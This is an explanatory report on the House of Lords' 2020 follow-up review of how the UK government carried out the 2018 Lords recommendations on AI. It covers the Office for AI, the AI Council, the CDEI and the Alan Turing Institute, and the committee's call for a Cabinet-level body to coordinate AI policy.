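# "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency": the House of Lords' 2020 verdict on how its 2018 AI recommendations were carried out

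## What did the 2020 report set out to check, and how?

*AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* assesses what the British government had done about the many recommendations on artificial intelligence in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which a House of Lords select committee published in April 2018. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the other select committees of the Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, published the assessment on 18 December 2020. Its verdict was mixed. In the House's launch notice, UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the former chair of the 2018 inquiry praised the government for setting up a range of advisory bodies but demanded much better coordination, starting at the top.

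### The 2018 report, and what ministers had already promised

The 2018 report came from the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee), a cross-party group of peers chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones. The House had asked the committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. *UK House of Lords AI Report*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy, says the 2018 report made technical, organisational and societal recommendations and added an ethical framework. *AI in the UK*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists the framework's five principles, which cover the common good of humanity, intelligible and fair systems, data rights and privacy, education for life alongside AI, and a ban on giving machines the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

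The AI Committee was cautious about regulation. In a later debate recorded in Hansard (2022), the official record of Parliament, Clement-Jones recalled that his colleagues had thought blanket regulation inappropriate. They wanted the government to look for gaps in the existing rules and regulators to have enough expertise to do their jobs.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the follow-up inquiry's first hearing that the report had made a huge impact (transcript in House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). In the 2022 debate, Lord Browne of Ladyton said it had a worldwide reputation for excellence, based on opinions people had volunteered to him. This is friendly testimony, and the report could have earned a good reputation even if ministers did only what they would have done anyway.

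That possibility matters a lot here, because much of what the government later reported as progress began somewhere else. Four bodies recur throughout the story:

- The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and it carries out and funds research. The government announced it in the Budget of March 2014, and it took on AI in 2017.
- The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the government on the use and governance of data and AI. The Chancellor announced it in the Budget of November 2017.
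- The AI Council was a non-statutory committee of independent experts who advised the government on AI. The government announced it in the Industrial Strategy, a white paper of the same month.
- The Office for AI was a joint unit of the digital and business departments, meant to coordinate AI policy across government. The Industrial Strategy announced this one too.

The AI Committee did not originate any of these ideas. Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had already called for an AI Council and a national role for the Turing Institute in their 2017 independent review of the AI industry for the government. They also proposed data trusts, in which an independent steward decides how data held by others is used and shared. Hall told the peers that data trusts were the review's first recommendation. She said the government-funded master's courses in AI for people without a technical background also came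 from the review.

The AI Sector Deal was an agreement between government, industry and universities to fund AI skills, research and adoption. Ministers published it ten days after the AI Committee reported, too soon for the £1 billion deal to have been written in response. Clement-Jones said with some pleasure in July 2018 that his committee had finished first, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018), a transcript that members and witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct. The government formally replied to the 2018 report in June 2018, by which time ministers had new commitments to point to.

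The AI Committee's own proposals included the five principles and the search for gaps in regulation. The peers also proposed a competition within the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a pot of public research money, to produce tools for checking whether training data represents diverse populations. They wanted the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, to help AI firms that struggled to raise money for growth, and they wanted a clear road map for success. A fair assessment of implementation would give most weight to proposals like these. The existence of an AI Council in 2020 mainly shows that the government had kept a promise it made before the Lords reported.

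### Why a follow-up needed a new procedure

The AI Committee was a special inquiry committee. The House sets up this type of committee to examine a single subject, and it disbands once it has reported. Ministers reply to the report and the House debates it, but nobody then has the job of checking what happened.

Several former chairs complained about the lack of follow-up at the July 2018 hearing. Baroness Tyler of Enfield, who had chaired an inquiry into financial exclusion, called it the greatest weakness of the system. She had chased ministers and regulators herself, with no staff. Lord Filkin had visited government departments after his own inquiry and found that officials had never read its report. Clement-Jones wanted the responsible minister to appear before a reconvened committee as soon as the government had replied, and to give an update every year.

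Clement-Jones got part of what he had asked for, a single check made on request, which was much lighter than the annual one he wanted. In July 2019 the Liaison Committee finished a review of the whole committee system and proposed a form of follow-up, which its chair, Lord McFall of Alcluith, put to the House that October. McFall explained in Hansard's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019) that the former chair of a special inquiry could ask the Liaison Committee to return to the subject at a convenient point. If the Liaison Committee agreed, it would co-opt the former chair and three former members, take evidence and publish a short report, to which the government would have to respond. UK Parliament's *New Select Committee on Public Services proposed* gives the number of evidence sessions as two or three.

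AI was the first subject to go through the new procedure, according to the launch announcement, which WiredGov republished as *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020). Clement-Jones returned with four former colleagues, one more than the 2019 plan provided for: the Bishop of Oxford, Lord Hollick, Baroness Rock and Lord St John of Bletso.

### The evidence, in order

McFall began by writing to the government on 30 January 2020 with detailed questions about the 2018 recommendations. The science minister, Amanda Solloway (2020), replied on 14 August, after the first wave of the pandemic, and said that she had gathered input from policy and delivery teams across government.

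Her answers varied in quality. Asked whether the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, was keeping pace with AI, she cited a year-old data unit of about 25 people and a machine-learning tool that ranks documents by relevance in merger cases. She also said candidly that lawyers had found trust law unsuitable for data trusts. But when McFall asked what consideration the government had given to the competition for dataset-checking tools, she described a £33.7 million research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems and several other grants. She never said whether anyone had considered the competition, though a reader skimming her answer would think the recommendation was in hand.

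The hearings followed by video link on the morning of 14 October 2020. Nine witnesses appeared in three sessions, which are listed in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Decisions Document* (2020).

| Start | Witness | Post | Connection with the matter under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | Wendy Hall | Professor of computer science, Southampton | Member of the AI Council; chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute; co-author of the 2017 review |
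| 9.30 | Michael Wooldridge | Professor of computer science, Oxford | Programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute |
| 9.30 | Daniel Susskind | Fellow in economics, Balliol College, Oxford | None evident |
| 10.15 | Simon McDougall | Deputy Information Commissioner | His office, the data protection regulator, wrote AI guidance with the Turing Institute |
| 10.15 | Carly Kind | Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI | Hall chaired her institute |
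| 10.15 | Roger Taylor | Chair of the CDEI | Led one of the four bodies |
| 11.00 | Amanda Solloway | Science minister | Signed the August letter |
| 11.00 | Caroline Dinenage | Minister for digital and culture | Her department shared the Office for AI |
| 11.00 | Lorna Gratton | Director of digital and technology policy in Dinenage's department | Co-head of the Office for AI |

Each session had its own subject, and the first covered the current and predicted impact of AI. Clement-Jones opened by repeating a question he had asked three years earlier, about the biggest opportunities and risks of the next five years, so that he could compare the two returning witnesses' answers with their earlier ones. Wooldridge had reread his evidence from 2017, when he and Hall had both said the country was desperately short of training capacity. He now thought the country was addressing the shortage but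 still had a long way to go.

The advance programme in UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020) listed questions for the second session on ethics, whether regulation was keeping up, how to balance privacy against the public good, and whether the various bodies worked together effectively. In the third session, the two ministers and Gratton took questions on the government's AI strategy and its use of AI.

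Seven members of the Liaison Committee attended, but in the first and third sessions the five veterans of the AI Committee asked the witnesses every question, and McFall did little more than open and close. The veterans also wrote the report. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) records McFall explaining at the end of the morning that Clement-Jones and his members would draft it and send it to the Liaison Committee for agreement. Ministers seem to have seen it as the old committee's work. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the minister addressed her reply to Clement-Jones and thanked the AI Committee, which had disbanded nearly three years earlier.

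### How far the method can be trusted

The follow-up was small compared with the 2018 inquiry, which had run for about nine months. It had one exchange of letters and one morning of hearings, and the list of publications in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) contains no written submissions. No AI company gave evidence, and neither did any local council, although one of the report's main conclusions concerned the use of data and technology by local as well as national government.

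With so few witnesses, a single remark could shape the findings. Wooldridge told the first session that "AI will become embedded in everything we do" and that it wouldn't necessarily make huge numbers of people redundant, "but it will make people redundant". The findings in the launch notice repeat the first two statements almost word for word, but omit the third and turn instead to new jobs and skills after the pandemic. Susskind, the one labour economist on the panel, had argued that the pandemic was increasing the threat of automation, especially for low-paid workers. Hall and Wooldridge were both less gloomy, and Susskind may well have been wrong, but one morning of evidence was not enough to settle the question.

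The facts about progress came largely from the government. Solloway's letter was the only systematic account of what had happened to the 2018 recommendations, and the inquiry's publications include no independent auditor's report on it. The peers could press ministers on points they knew about, but they had no means of going through dozens of answers line by line. This weakness matters far more for judging whether the government's measures were working than for confirming that a body existed or a course had opened, which anyone could check.

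Five people who had helped to make the recommendations were now judging how well the government had followed them, so they also had a stake in the findings. Such a group will tend to think its old advice was important. Some of them also had ties to the bodies under review. Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford both sat on the board of the CDEI, and the Bishop had been a founding member, according to his speech in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford speaks in a debate on artificial intelligence* (2022). The report they helped to prepare proposed that the CDEI should write national standards for ethical AI, which would have made it a more important organisation. Hall, who sat on the AI Council, used her one recommendation of the morning to ask for a stronger Office for AI and to urge ministers to listen to the Council. When Clement-Jones asked the first panel for a one-word answer on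 whether the UK was as internationally competitive as at the time of the original inquiry, Hall said yes, while Susskind and Wooldridge said no.

The Liaison Committee disclosed these interests in *Declarations of interest for the artificial intelligence follow-up inquiry* (2020), published the day before the hearings, and members repeated them aloud. Rock and the Bishop named the CDEI. Hollick mentioned his directorship of the engineering company Honeywell, and Clement-Jones his consultancies with the law firm DLA Piper and with the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The proposal to enlarge the CDEI's role deserves somewhat less weight because of the members' ties to it. The criticism of the government is less likely to reflect bias, since board members of a government advisory body had no obvious reason to be harsh on ministers.

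Questioners who know the subject are also very useful, and in a field this small they were bound to have connections. Clement-Jones, for example, did work for the Council of Europe. In the third session he asked whether the Council's work, or the CDEI's recent survey of AI risks, had identified any early candidates for new regulation. A peer new to the subject would probably not have known to ask. Gratton, who had just described how well existing law covered AI, replied that she had no specific thoughts on the matter.

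## What had the new AI bodies and the Alan Turing Institute done by 2020?

The Liaison Committee commended the government for its "considered range of bodies" advising on AI "over the long term" (paragraph 71 in the UK Government's reprint of the conclusions). The praise was for setting the bodies up, and what they had done by late 2020 varied a lot. The Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute had published practical guidance for departments. The AI Council had spent much of its first year choosing topics and planning surveys, and was only then finishing its first major piece of advice. The CDEI had just completed the last review in its first work programme. "Long term" proved optimistic, because the AI Council held its final meeting in 2023 and ministers dropped the names of the Office for AI and the CDEI in February 2024.

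### The Office for AI

Besides coordinating policy, the Office for AI served as the AI Council's secretariat and worked to deliver the commitments in the AI Sector Deal, according to Solloway's August letter. But in 2018, according to the law firm CMS, the AI Committee had asked the Office to work with the CDEI to find gaps in existing regulation, and to draw on regulators' expertise for any new rules. The CDEI ended up doing most of the search for gaps, while the Office produced guidance and courses.

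In 2019 the Office and the Government Digital Service, which develops digital services for central government, published a guide to using AI in the public sector. Solloway called it the first of its kind in the world. The Office then seconded an official to a World Economic Forum centre in San Francisco to help write guidelines for government departments buying AI, piloted them with the business department and published a British version in June 2020. That autumn, the Office and the government's central buying agency launched an online marketplace for AI products and services that local councils could also use.

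Nobody knew yet whether buyers were following the guidelines. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for the third session, Clement-Jones asked whether the guidelines needed a stronger compliance mechanism, and Gratton said it "remains to be seen what level of compliance we get". That was a fair answer four months after the guidelines were published. It was less so by May 2022, when Clement-Jones complained in the debate recorded in Hansard that the Procurement Bill then before Parliament contained nothing relevant to them.

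The skills work is easier to count. By August 2020 the Office and its delivery partner, the Institute of Coding, had helped to create over 70 places on master's courses, with backing from companies such as DeepMind and Cisco. The first students had started in October 2019. A much larger scheme opened in autumn 2020, with £13.5 million for conversion courses in AI and data science. It had 2,500 places and up to 1,000 scholarships to attract people from underrepresented groups. Of the first students to win scholarships, 76 per cent were women, 45 per cent were Black and 24 per cent were disabled, according to the AI Council's minutes of 3 December 2020. These figures suggest that the scholarships reached the people they were aimed at, but they are little guide to the makeup of the whole intake. Ministers also cited 1,000 new PhDs, but these were due over five years, so it was too soon to judge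 them.

The Office did all this in a disrupted year. Gratton took over as co-head in May 2020 from Gila Sacks, who left for the NHS's Covid testing service. Gratton appeared before the peers in place of Sana Khareghani, who was unwell, and by December the Office had an acting head, Tim Cook. In the first session, Hall asked for a stronger Office and warned that working across government was hard for it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). The committee's numbered conclusions don't repeat her request, but they do give the Office extra work, asking it to help regulators understand the risks of AI and to monitor how many of them took a proposed training course.

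In February 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced that the government would stop using the Office for AI as a separate brand, UKAuthority reported. This accompanied the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation. The Office had begun as a unit shared between two departments but by then sat inside one, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so one obvious reason for a separate name had gone.

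### The AI Council

Ministers accepted the Hall–Pesenti proposal for an AI Council in 2017 but did not announce its members until May 2019. According to CMS, the Liaison Committee could not establish the reason for the delay. In its 2018 report, the AI Committee had already asked industry to set up voluntary ways of telling consumers when AI was making significant or sensitive decisions about them, and asked the Council to consider how best to develop and introduce these.

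At its first meeting, on 9 September 2019, the AI Council agreed to concentrate instead on data, skills, and "narrative and perception", with health as a unifying aim, according to its minutes (2019). The second meeting, on 5 December, fell just before a general election, so officials attended "in listening mode only" and the AI Council's December minutes (2019) describe the meeting as informal. By then, more than 500 people and organisations had offered to help the working groups.

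In her letter of August 2020, Solloway confirmed both dates but wrongly said that the Council had met only on those two occasions. The AI Council's minutes of 9 March (2020) show a third meeting, which Solloway attended and helped to open, and which she mentioned in another answer in the same letter. The AI Council's June minutes (2020) show another meeting, held by video on 11 June, so the Council had met four times by the time she signed the letter.

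Most likely, officials drafted the answer soon after McFall's questions arrived in January and nobody updated it. The mistake made the government's record look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness more than spin. Still, the letter was the peers' main source on progress, and it was wrong about something the minister had seen for herself.

Four meetings had produced little by then. In March the data group had just sent out a survey of how organisations share data, the skills group was about to ask its network for suggestions on diversity, and the narratives group was still refining its questions. The Council then paused all three groups to help the government respond to the pandemic. Dinenage told the peers in October that the Council had a working group "dedicated to getting the narrative about AI right", and the committee quoted this in its report, according to CMS. The minutes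 for June, September and December 2020 give no results from that group. None of the minutes from 2019 and 2020 record a discussion of the consumer notices that the AI Committee had asked for.

The Council did produce the *AI Roadmap*. The idea came from the June meeting, where members discussed one government consultation after another and decided that they needed their own vision and a more detailed plan to accompany it. After more than 50 meetings with people in the field, the Council published the roadmap on 6 January 2021. Cooley's *UK AI Roadmap* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports over 100 contributing experts and 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and public trust, and adoption in areas such as health, climate and defence. The Council urged the government to "double-down" on its recent investment in AI and to write a national AI strategy.

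The Liaison Committee had asked for a national strategy less than three weeks earlier. Ministers noted in their reply that the committee's message was "echoed" in the Roadmap, but the two were not entirely independent. In October, Hall, a Council member, told the peers about the unpublished Roadmap and urged ministers to listen to the Council. In paragraph 21 of its report, the committee likewise says the government must make sure it is listening to the Council's advice.

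The government had met the largest request, for a National AI Strategy, by the time of the Lords debate in May 2022. The Council and the Lords had both asked for one, so it is hard to say who deserves the credit. Ministers were vaguer about the committee's specific request that the Council identify the industries most at risk from automation and their skills gaps. They answered that skills were a central pillar of the Roadmap and that they were considering its recommendations. In May 2021 the government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) listed the easy steps, which were setting up the Council and publishing the Roadmap.

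The Council held its final meeting on 21 June 2023. On its *AI Council* page, the government credited members with a significant contribution to its AI strategy and said it would invite them to advise DSIT as individuals, but it gave no reason for ending the Council. Individual advisers can be just as expert, but they have no joint meetings or minutes, which an outsider would have needed to check Solloway's letter.

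### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In 2018 the AI Committee asked the CDEI to work with the Office for AI to find regulatory gaps, and to draw up a code of ethics for AI across the public and private sectors. The peers wanted the code "with a degree of urgency" and with help from the AI Council and the Turing Institute. By late 2020 the CDEI had made real progress on finding regulatory gaps but had not produced the code, and the committee responded by asking it for national standards.

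The CDEI published its first formal report to the government on 4 February 2020. It covered online targeting, which means using data about people to decide what they see on the internet. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, said in the *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) for the second session that, as part of the work, staff brought groups of people together, explained how microtargeting worked and asked what they found acceptable.

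The AI Barometer followed in June. The CDEI worked with regulators, companies and civil society organisations to map the opportunities, risks and possible regulatory gaps in five sectors: finance, energy and utilities, criminal justice, digital and social media, and health and social care. This was the closest anyone had come to the search for gaps requested in 2018. Taylor told the peers that social media did need new law, but that much more often laws already existed and nobody quite knew how to apply them to AI. The committee thought policymakers could use the Barometer to understand the risks better and to see where regulation was needed.

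The third major piece of work was a review of bias in algorithmic decision-making, and Solloway's letter was wrong about this too. She wrote in August that the CDEI had published the report in early April, but it almost certainly did so between mid-October and the start of December 2020. On 14 October Taylor was still telling the peers about "the work we are doing on bias". The Council's minutes of 3 December list the final report among recent developments, and ministers were still calling it recent in February 2021. April may have been the planned date before the pandemic, and a later editor may have changed the sentence to the past tense.

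Taylor explained that bias has many definitions and that any system will fail at least one measure of it, so a responsible organisation has to choose a measure and be open about why. The report dealt with algorithms used in significant decisions about individuals and made recommendations to government, regulators and industry. Ministers promised to respond "in due course".

When McFall asked what assessment the government had made of the CDEI, Solloway replied that it was "too early to make an assessment". This was a weak answer, since the CDEI dated from 2018 and, by her own (mistaken) account, had published both of its first reviews. The committee was much more confident in the CDEI, and wanted it to lead the national and international conversation on putting ethics into practice, challenge unethical uses of AI by other governments, and help train regulators. Clement-Jones said in 2022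 that the committee had also urged the government to give the CDEI a statutory footing, but the conclusions that the government reprinted contain no such request. CMS attributes the idea to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, another advisory body, which had recommended it in February 2020.

Ministers would not commit to any of the big expansion that the peers proposed for the CDEI. They said twice in their reply that they were still considering what its future functions should be. Their provisional list included monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, but not setting standards. The CDEI's role was already in doubt before the Lords report. The AI Council's minutes of 17 September 2020 show members asking a minister about its "ongoing role".

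The expansion did not happen. In February 2024, Donelan announced the CDEI's new name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which she said better reflected its work on tools and techniques for responsible adoption. A later minister, Murray (2025), said in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the remit stayed the same. On 22 January 2025, the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its work would move into two other parts of DSIT, an expanded Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit. Murray (2025) confirmed in a separate written answer that the work on responsible use of AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies went to the Government Digital Service. The committee had wanted the CDEI to work independently, but its functions were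 split between teams in a government department.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Solloway described the Turing Institute's fundamental research as "upstream" of the CDEI, which would turn the latest academic thinking into advice that ministers could act on. But the institute also produced some of the most practical guidance of the period, so its record doesn't fit this division very well.

The best example is *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, which the institute wrote in 2019 as part of the Office for AI's guidance project. Ministers adopted it as the official public-sector framework for responsible AI. It sets out broad values for considering a project's possible effects, practical principles for design and use, and a governance process for applying them. The Ministry of Justice was working with the institute to adapt it for criminal justice. The Liaison Committee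 was less impressed than Solloway and concluded, according to CMS, that guidance written for the public sector could not be the basis for a national framework that developers could apply and the public could understand.

The institute also worked with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on *Explaining AI Decisions*, a three-part guide to making AI systems understandable to the people who use them and the people they affect. A consultation draft appeared in December 2019, and the deputy commissioner, Simon McDougall, told the peers in October 2020 that the regulator had since published the work. The guide asks organisations to be transparent and accountable, consider the context and reflect on the system's impacts. Companies had more reason to read it than most AI ethics documents of the time, because the regulator had legal powers over personal data.

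Solloway pointed to shared members as a link between the institute, the CDEI and the AI Council. Adrian Weller, a programme director at the Turing, sat on the CDEI's board. Two CDEI board members, Patricia Hodgson and Kriti Sharma, sat on the Council, as did the Turing's director, Adrian Smith. According to the minutes, Hodgson attended five of the Council's six meetings from September 2019 to December 2020. Smith attended one, the informal meeting before the election, and Sharma also attended one. They may well have kept in touch in other ways, but the link through the Council depended mostly on Hodgson.

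The institute's core public funding was modest. Since 2015 it had received about £5 million a year towards its running costs from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had recently extended the grant to the end of March 2022. Part of an initial £22 million for capital spending had gone on its offices in the British Library. For everything else the institute relied on its partner universities, companies, charities and individual research grants. In autumn 2019 it appointed the first five fellows in the scheme that carried the Turing name, but the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, led the next phase, which included £20 million for 15 researchers announced in November 2020.

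Hall wanted the institute to do more. She told the peers that it could coordinate all the universities working on AI, and was well placed to do so because it was not a university itself. She also mentioned that its funding was under review. In September, her colleagues on the AI Council broadly agreed that it should grow into a nationwide brand supporting regional networks. The council's *AI Roadmap* then gave the institute its own section, headed "local presences and global reach". Hall was involved in all of this, so it is really one argument made in several places. The Liaison Committee did not take up that argument in its conclusions, which mention the institute only as a contributor to the proposed training for regulators.

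By May 2022 the institute had also taken on a new AI standards hub. Clement-Jones told the Lords he hoped the institute would use it to work out "at pace" how to regulate the riskiest uses of AI.

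## Why did the committee say that coordination must start at the top?

The Liaison Committee thought nobody senior enough was steering AI policy as a whole. After praising the government's range of advisory bodies, the peers wrote that there must be "more and better coordination, and it must start at the top" (paragraph 72 in the UK Government reprint). They wanted a new Cabinet committee to direct AI policy and the use of data and technology by national and local government. Its first task would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy, which would consider whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient. The peers also told ministers to take immediate steps to appoint a Chief Data Officer, who would champion AI in the public service.

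Ministers published a national AI strategy in September 2021. They did not agree to the Cabinet committee, and they answered the request for a Chief Data Officer by pointing to three people in other jobs.

### What a Cabinet committee could add

A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who take decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet. Those decisions bind every department, so the committee can settle disputes between departments or make a reluctant one follow a common rule. The Office for AI had no such power. Its staff could write guidance and bring people together, but they worked for ministers in two departments, and neither minister could give orders to the Home Office or the Treasury.

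The UK Government response shows that the work had already spread well beyond those two departments. The Government Digital Service, which answered to a Cabinet Office minister, was responsible for getting government itself to use AI. The education department and the department for housing and local government were also involved in planning for the effects of automation on jobs.

The idea of a Cabinet committee seems to have come from the peers themselves. No witness in the second or third session proposed one, and Hall's request for a stronger Office for AI was more modest.

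### The grid and the single minister

The peers got some of their best evidence from the ministers themselves. In the House of Lords Liaison Committee transcript, Clement-Jones asked for the government's AI priorities over the next one, three and five years. Solloway answered with courses, PhD places and fellowships, then named six separate plans that would shape AI policy, remarking that "there are lots of strategies". She did not say which would come first. She also called the national data strategy "recently published", but a few minutes later Dinenage talked about what it would contain "when it is published". The strategy was out for consultation at the time, so both descriptions were defensible, but the ministers had plainly not coordinated their answers.

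Baroness Rock then asked how government was using AI and who governed it. Solloway cited the agency that oversees Britain's annual roadworthiness tests. It had run a clustering model on three months of test data, combined the results with each garage's disciplinary record, and given every garage a risk score to help find fraud. This example counts somewhat against the peers' case, since the agency had built a useful tool without direction from a Cabinet committee.

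Solloway said she had asked for a grid showing who was responsible for what because she "was not quite sure where everything sat". Dinenage admitted that the grid looked complicated, but said of the spread of responsibilities, "I see that as a strength".

When Rock asked whether there should be a dedicated minister for AI, Dinenage replied that other departments might then disengage. She was in her sixth government department and had found that departments, and even parts of departments, worked in silos. As a health minister, she had inherited a draft strategy for carers that ignored children who were carers and carers who relied on the welfare system. She brought in other departments, and seven ministers from seven departments signed the final version. Clement-Jones called hers the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister he had yet heard.

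It is a decent argument against a single minister, but not against a Cabinet committee, which would give every department involved a seat and a share of the decisions. The carers strategy even supports the peers' case, because the departments worked together only after a minister intervened. Dinenage also said that the arrangement for AI worked as long as everyone got on, "which luckily Amanda and I do". Prime ministers often move ministers around, so that is a weak basis for a policy meant to last for years.

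### How well the bodies worked together

The heads of the new bodies were more positive. In the transcript of the House of Lords Liaison Committee's second session, McDougall describes coordination as "so far, so good", and Taylor says that the various bodies' efforts were going well and that they were all talking regularly. Both men were describing their own work, but they were also the most likely to notice if the bodies kept obstructing each other.

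Talking regularly is a fairly low standard, though. Asked a little later how well organised the government was to meet its AI objectives, Taylor, the chair of the CDEI, said there would be "a real benefit from greater co-ordination", through national leadership and clear objectives set by central government. So Taylor thought the advisers were cooperating well but still needed firmer direction from above, which is very close to what the committee concluded.

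Clement-Jones also asked where the Regulatory Horizons Council fitted in. This was a new expert body that advised on how regulation should adapt to new technology. McDougall said it was early days. Taylor explained that the council covered every industry, from 3D printing to genetic engineering, while the CDEI looked only at AI and was also interested in how organisations governed themselves. He acknowledged "a very clear overlap" where regulation and AI met, but was confident that the two bodies could avoid duplicating each other's work or pulling in opposite directions. Nobody at the hearing gave an example of the overlap wasting effort.

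The Regulatory Horizons Council was promised in a white paper recommended by the Ministerial Working Group on Future Regulation, which the government had set up to look ahead for areas where regulation needed to adapt to technologies such as AI. The council would do the same job. When McFall asked in January 2020 whether the working group still existed, Solloway did not say. Her letter listed the white paper and two meetings, in October 2018 and February 2019. There may have been later meetings, since the same letter undercounted the AI Council's. Even so, the ministers appear to have met twice and then handed their main task to yet another advisory body. This supports the peers' complaint about leadership, but the Cabinet committee they proposed would not be much use either if it rarely met.

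### The gap between Whitehall and local councils

Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the most concrete evidence of a failure. Her institute had studied local authorities' use of AI and other algorithmic systems, and she reported a gap between the standards that central government promoted and councils' ability to apply them. Councils lacked money and capacity, and felt they lacked the support and guidance to use these systems ethically. Taylor agreed that local bodies were not working to uniform standards. The CDEI was helping some councils, including Bristol, but he described a very steep learning curve.

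In the next session, Gratton called it "interesting and slightly disappointing" to hear that guidance was not reaching local government well, and said officials needed to make sure it did. Her answer covered only part of the problem, because Kind had said that councils were short of resources as well as support, and a council with no specialist staff will struggle to follow even excellent guidance.

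The peers included local government in the Cabinet committee's terms of reference. This was sensible because the committee could have brought together the departments that write AI guidance and those that fund councils. But councils are separately elected and make many of their own decisions, so the committee would have had less direct control over them than over Whitehall.

### The government's reply

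In their February 2021 covering letter to the UK Government response, ministers Dinenage and Solloway agreed that the government needed to focus on "establishing the right arrangements between institutions". They were much less forthcoming about the arrangements the peers had proposed.

| Request | Reply in February 2021 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee to direct AI policy | Shared responsibility across government ensures that it can realise the benefits of AI; a future strategy would consider governance, including at Cabinet committee level | Put off, and in effect refused |
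| A five-year AI strategy | Ministers are considering the AI Council's recommendation of a national strategy | Left open, then largely accepted |
| A review of whether the existing bodies suffice | No general review; ministers are considering the CDEI's future functions | Sidestepped |
| Direction of local government's use of data and technology | No answer on this point | Ignored |
| A Chief Data Officer | Three new digital leaders are about to start work | Sidestepped |

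The peers had wanted senior ministers to commission the strategy. In their reply on the Cabinet committee, ministers said that a strategy, if there was one, would consider whether senior ministers should be involved. Whoever wrote the strategy would therefore start without the authority that the peers thought it needed.

In September 2019 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, had already told ministers to appoint a Chief Data Officer "as a matter of urgency", according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*. The MPs wanted one person to be accountable for the government's use of data, and to be in post before the government developed its data strategy. Global Government Forum's *UK MPs call for ‘long overdue’ change in government’s approach to data* reported that the search had by then lasted more than two years,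 and that senior officials had said they first wanted "conditions for success" in place. It is fair to worry about appointing someone with a title but no power. But by October 2020 the data strategy was out for consultation and the peers were still asking for the appointment.

The reply named three leaders: Paul Willmott, chair of the new Central Digital and Data Office; Joanna Davinson, its executive director; and Tom Read, chief executive of the Government Digital Service. The new office took on responsibility for data, but ministers did not say which of the three would champion AI or answer for the safe use of public data. They said only that the new leaders were reviewing the government's digital and data programme, and that governance would be considered as part of this.

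### The strategy and the debate of May 2022

The National AI Strategy appeared nine months after the Lords report. It covered ten years instead of five and had three aims: to invest in the long-term needs of the AI sector, to spread the benefits to every industry and region, and to get the governance of AI right. The Office for AI was responsible for overseeing it.

The Lords debated the committee's report on 25 May 2022, seventeen months after publication. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones called the strategy's objectives "absolutely spot on" and thanked the Office for AI. By then the government had produced a framework for automated decisions in the public sector and a transparency standard for algorithms, but he could see no mechanism to make central or local government comply. He said the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself", and he still wanted coordination and compliance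 "at the highest level".

The Bishop of Oxford agreed that the country did not yet have a robust coordinating body, though he thought each field needed its own approach. Baroness Merron, speaking for Labour, said that the plan had to come from the heart of government, and asked how well the strategy had brought different parts of government together. Lord Bilimoria, then president of the Confederation of British Industry, said people regularly asked him why digital policy was handled by the culture department and not the business department.

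Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, made the best case against centralising everything. He expected AI to become part of every industry, so in most areas he preferred to leave its regulation to the regulators who already knew the industry. However, the Liaison Committee had also backed sector regulators, and a Cabinet committee could set the overall direction without taking over their work.

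The minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, promised an update on the strategy in a forthcoming action plan. He said the government was looking at ways to coordinate the regulators, but did not take up the request for coordination among ministers. He also did not mention a Chief Data Officer, although Clement-Jones had not raised it in his speech either. Clement-Jones was gracious about the reply, given what he called the "tricky cross-departmental need to pull everything together", but said members always wanted "stronger meat".

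The strategy soon lost prominence. In evidence published by UK Parliament after the AI Council closed in 2023, Hall said she could not tell whether there was a functioning AI strategy, and that the government seemed to be focusing on a new taskforce. She also said that ministers had "quietly let go" the CDEI's board that August. Hall no longer had an official role and was relying partly on the press, so she may have missed work inside government. But she had helped to call for the strategy, and if she could not tell whether it was working, most people outside Whitehall were unlikely to know.

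### What MPs found in 2025

The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found much the same problem in March 2024. The Cabinet Office was mainly responsible for the public sector's use of AI and the science department, DSIT, for wider AI policy, but their governance was poorly coordinated. A draft strategy for AI in the public sector did not specify which department owned it. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) recounts these findings and what the government did next. After the general election of July 2024, ministers moved the Cabinet Office's digital teams into DSIT. In January 2025 they merged these teams into a new Government Digital Service under a Government Chief Digital Officer, who ranks just below the head of a department.

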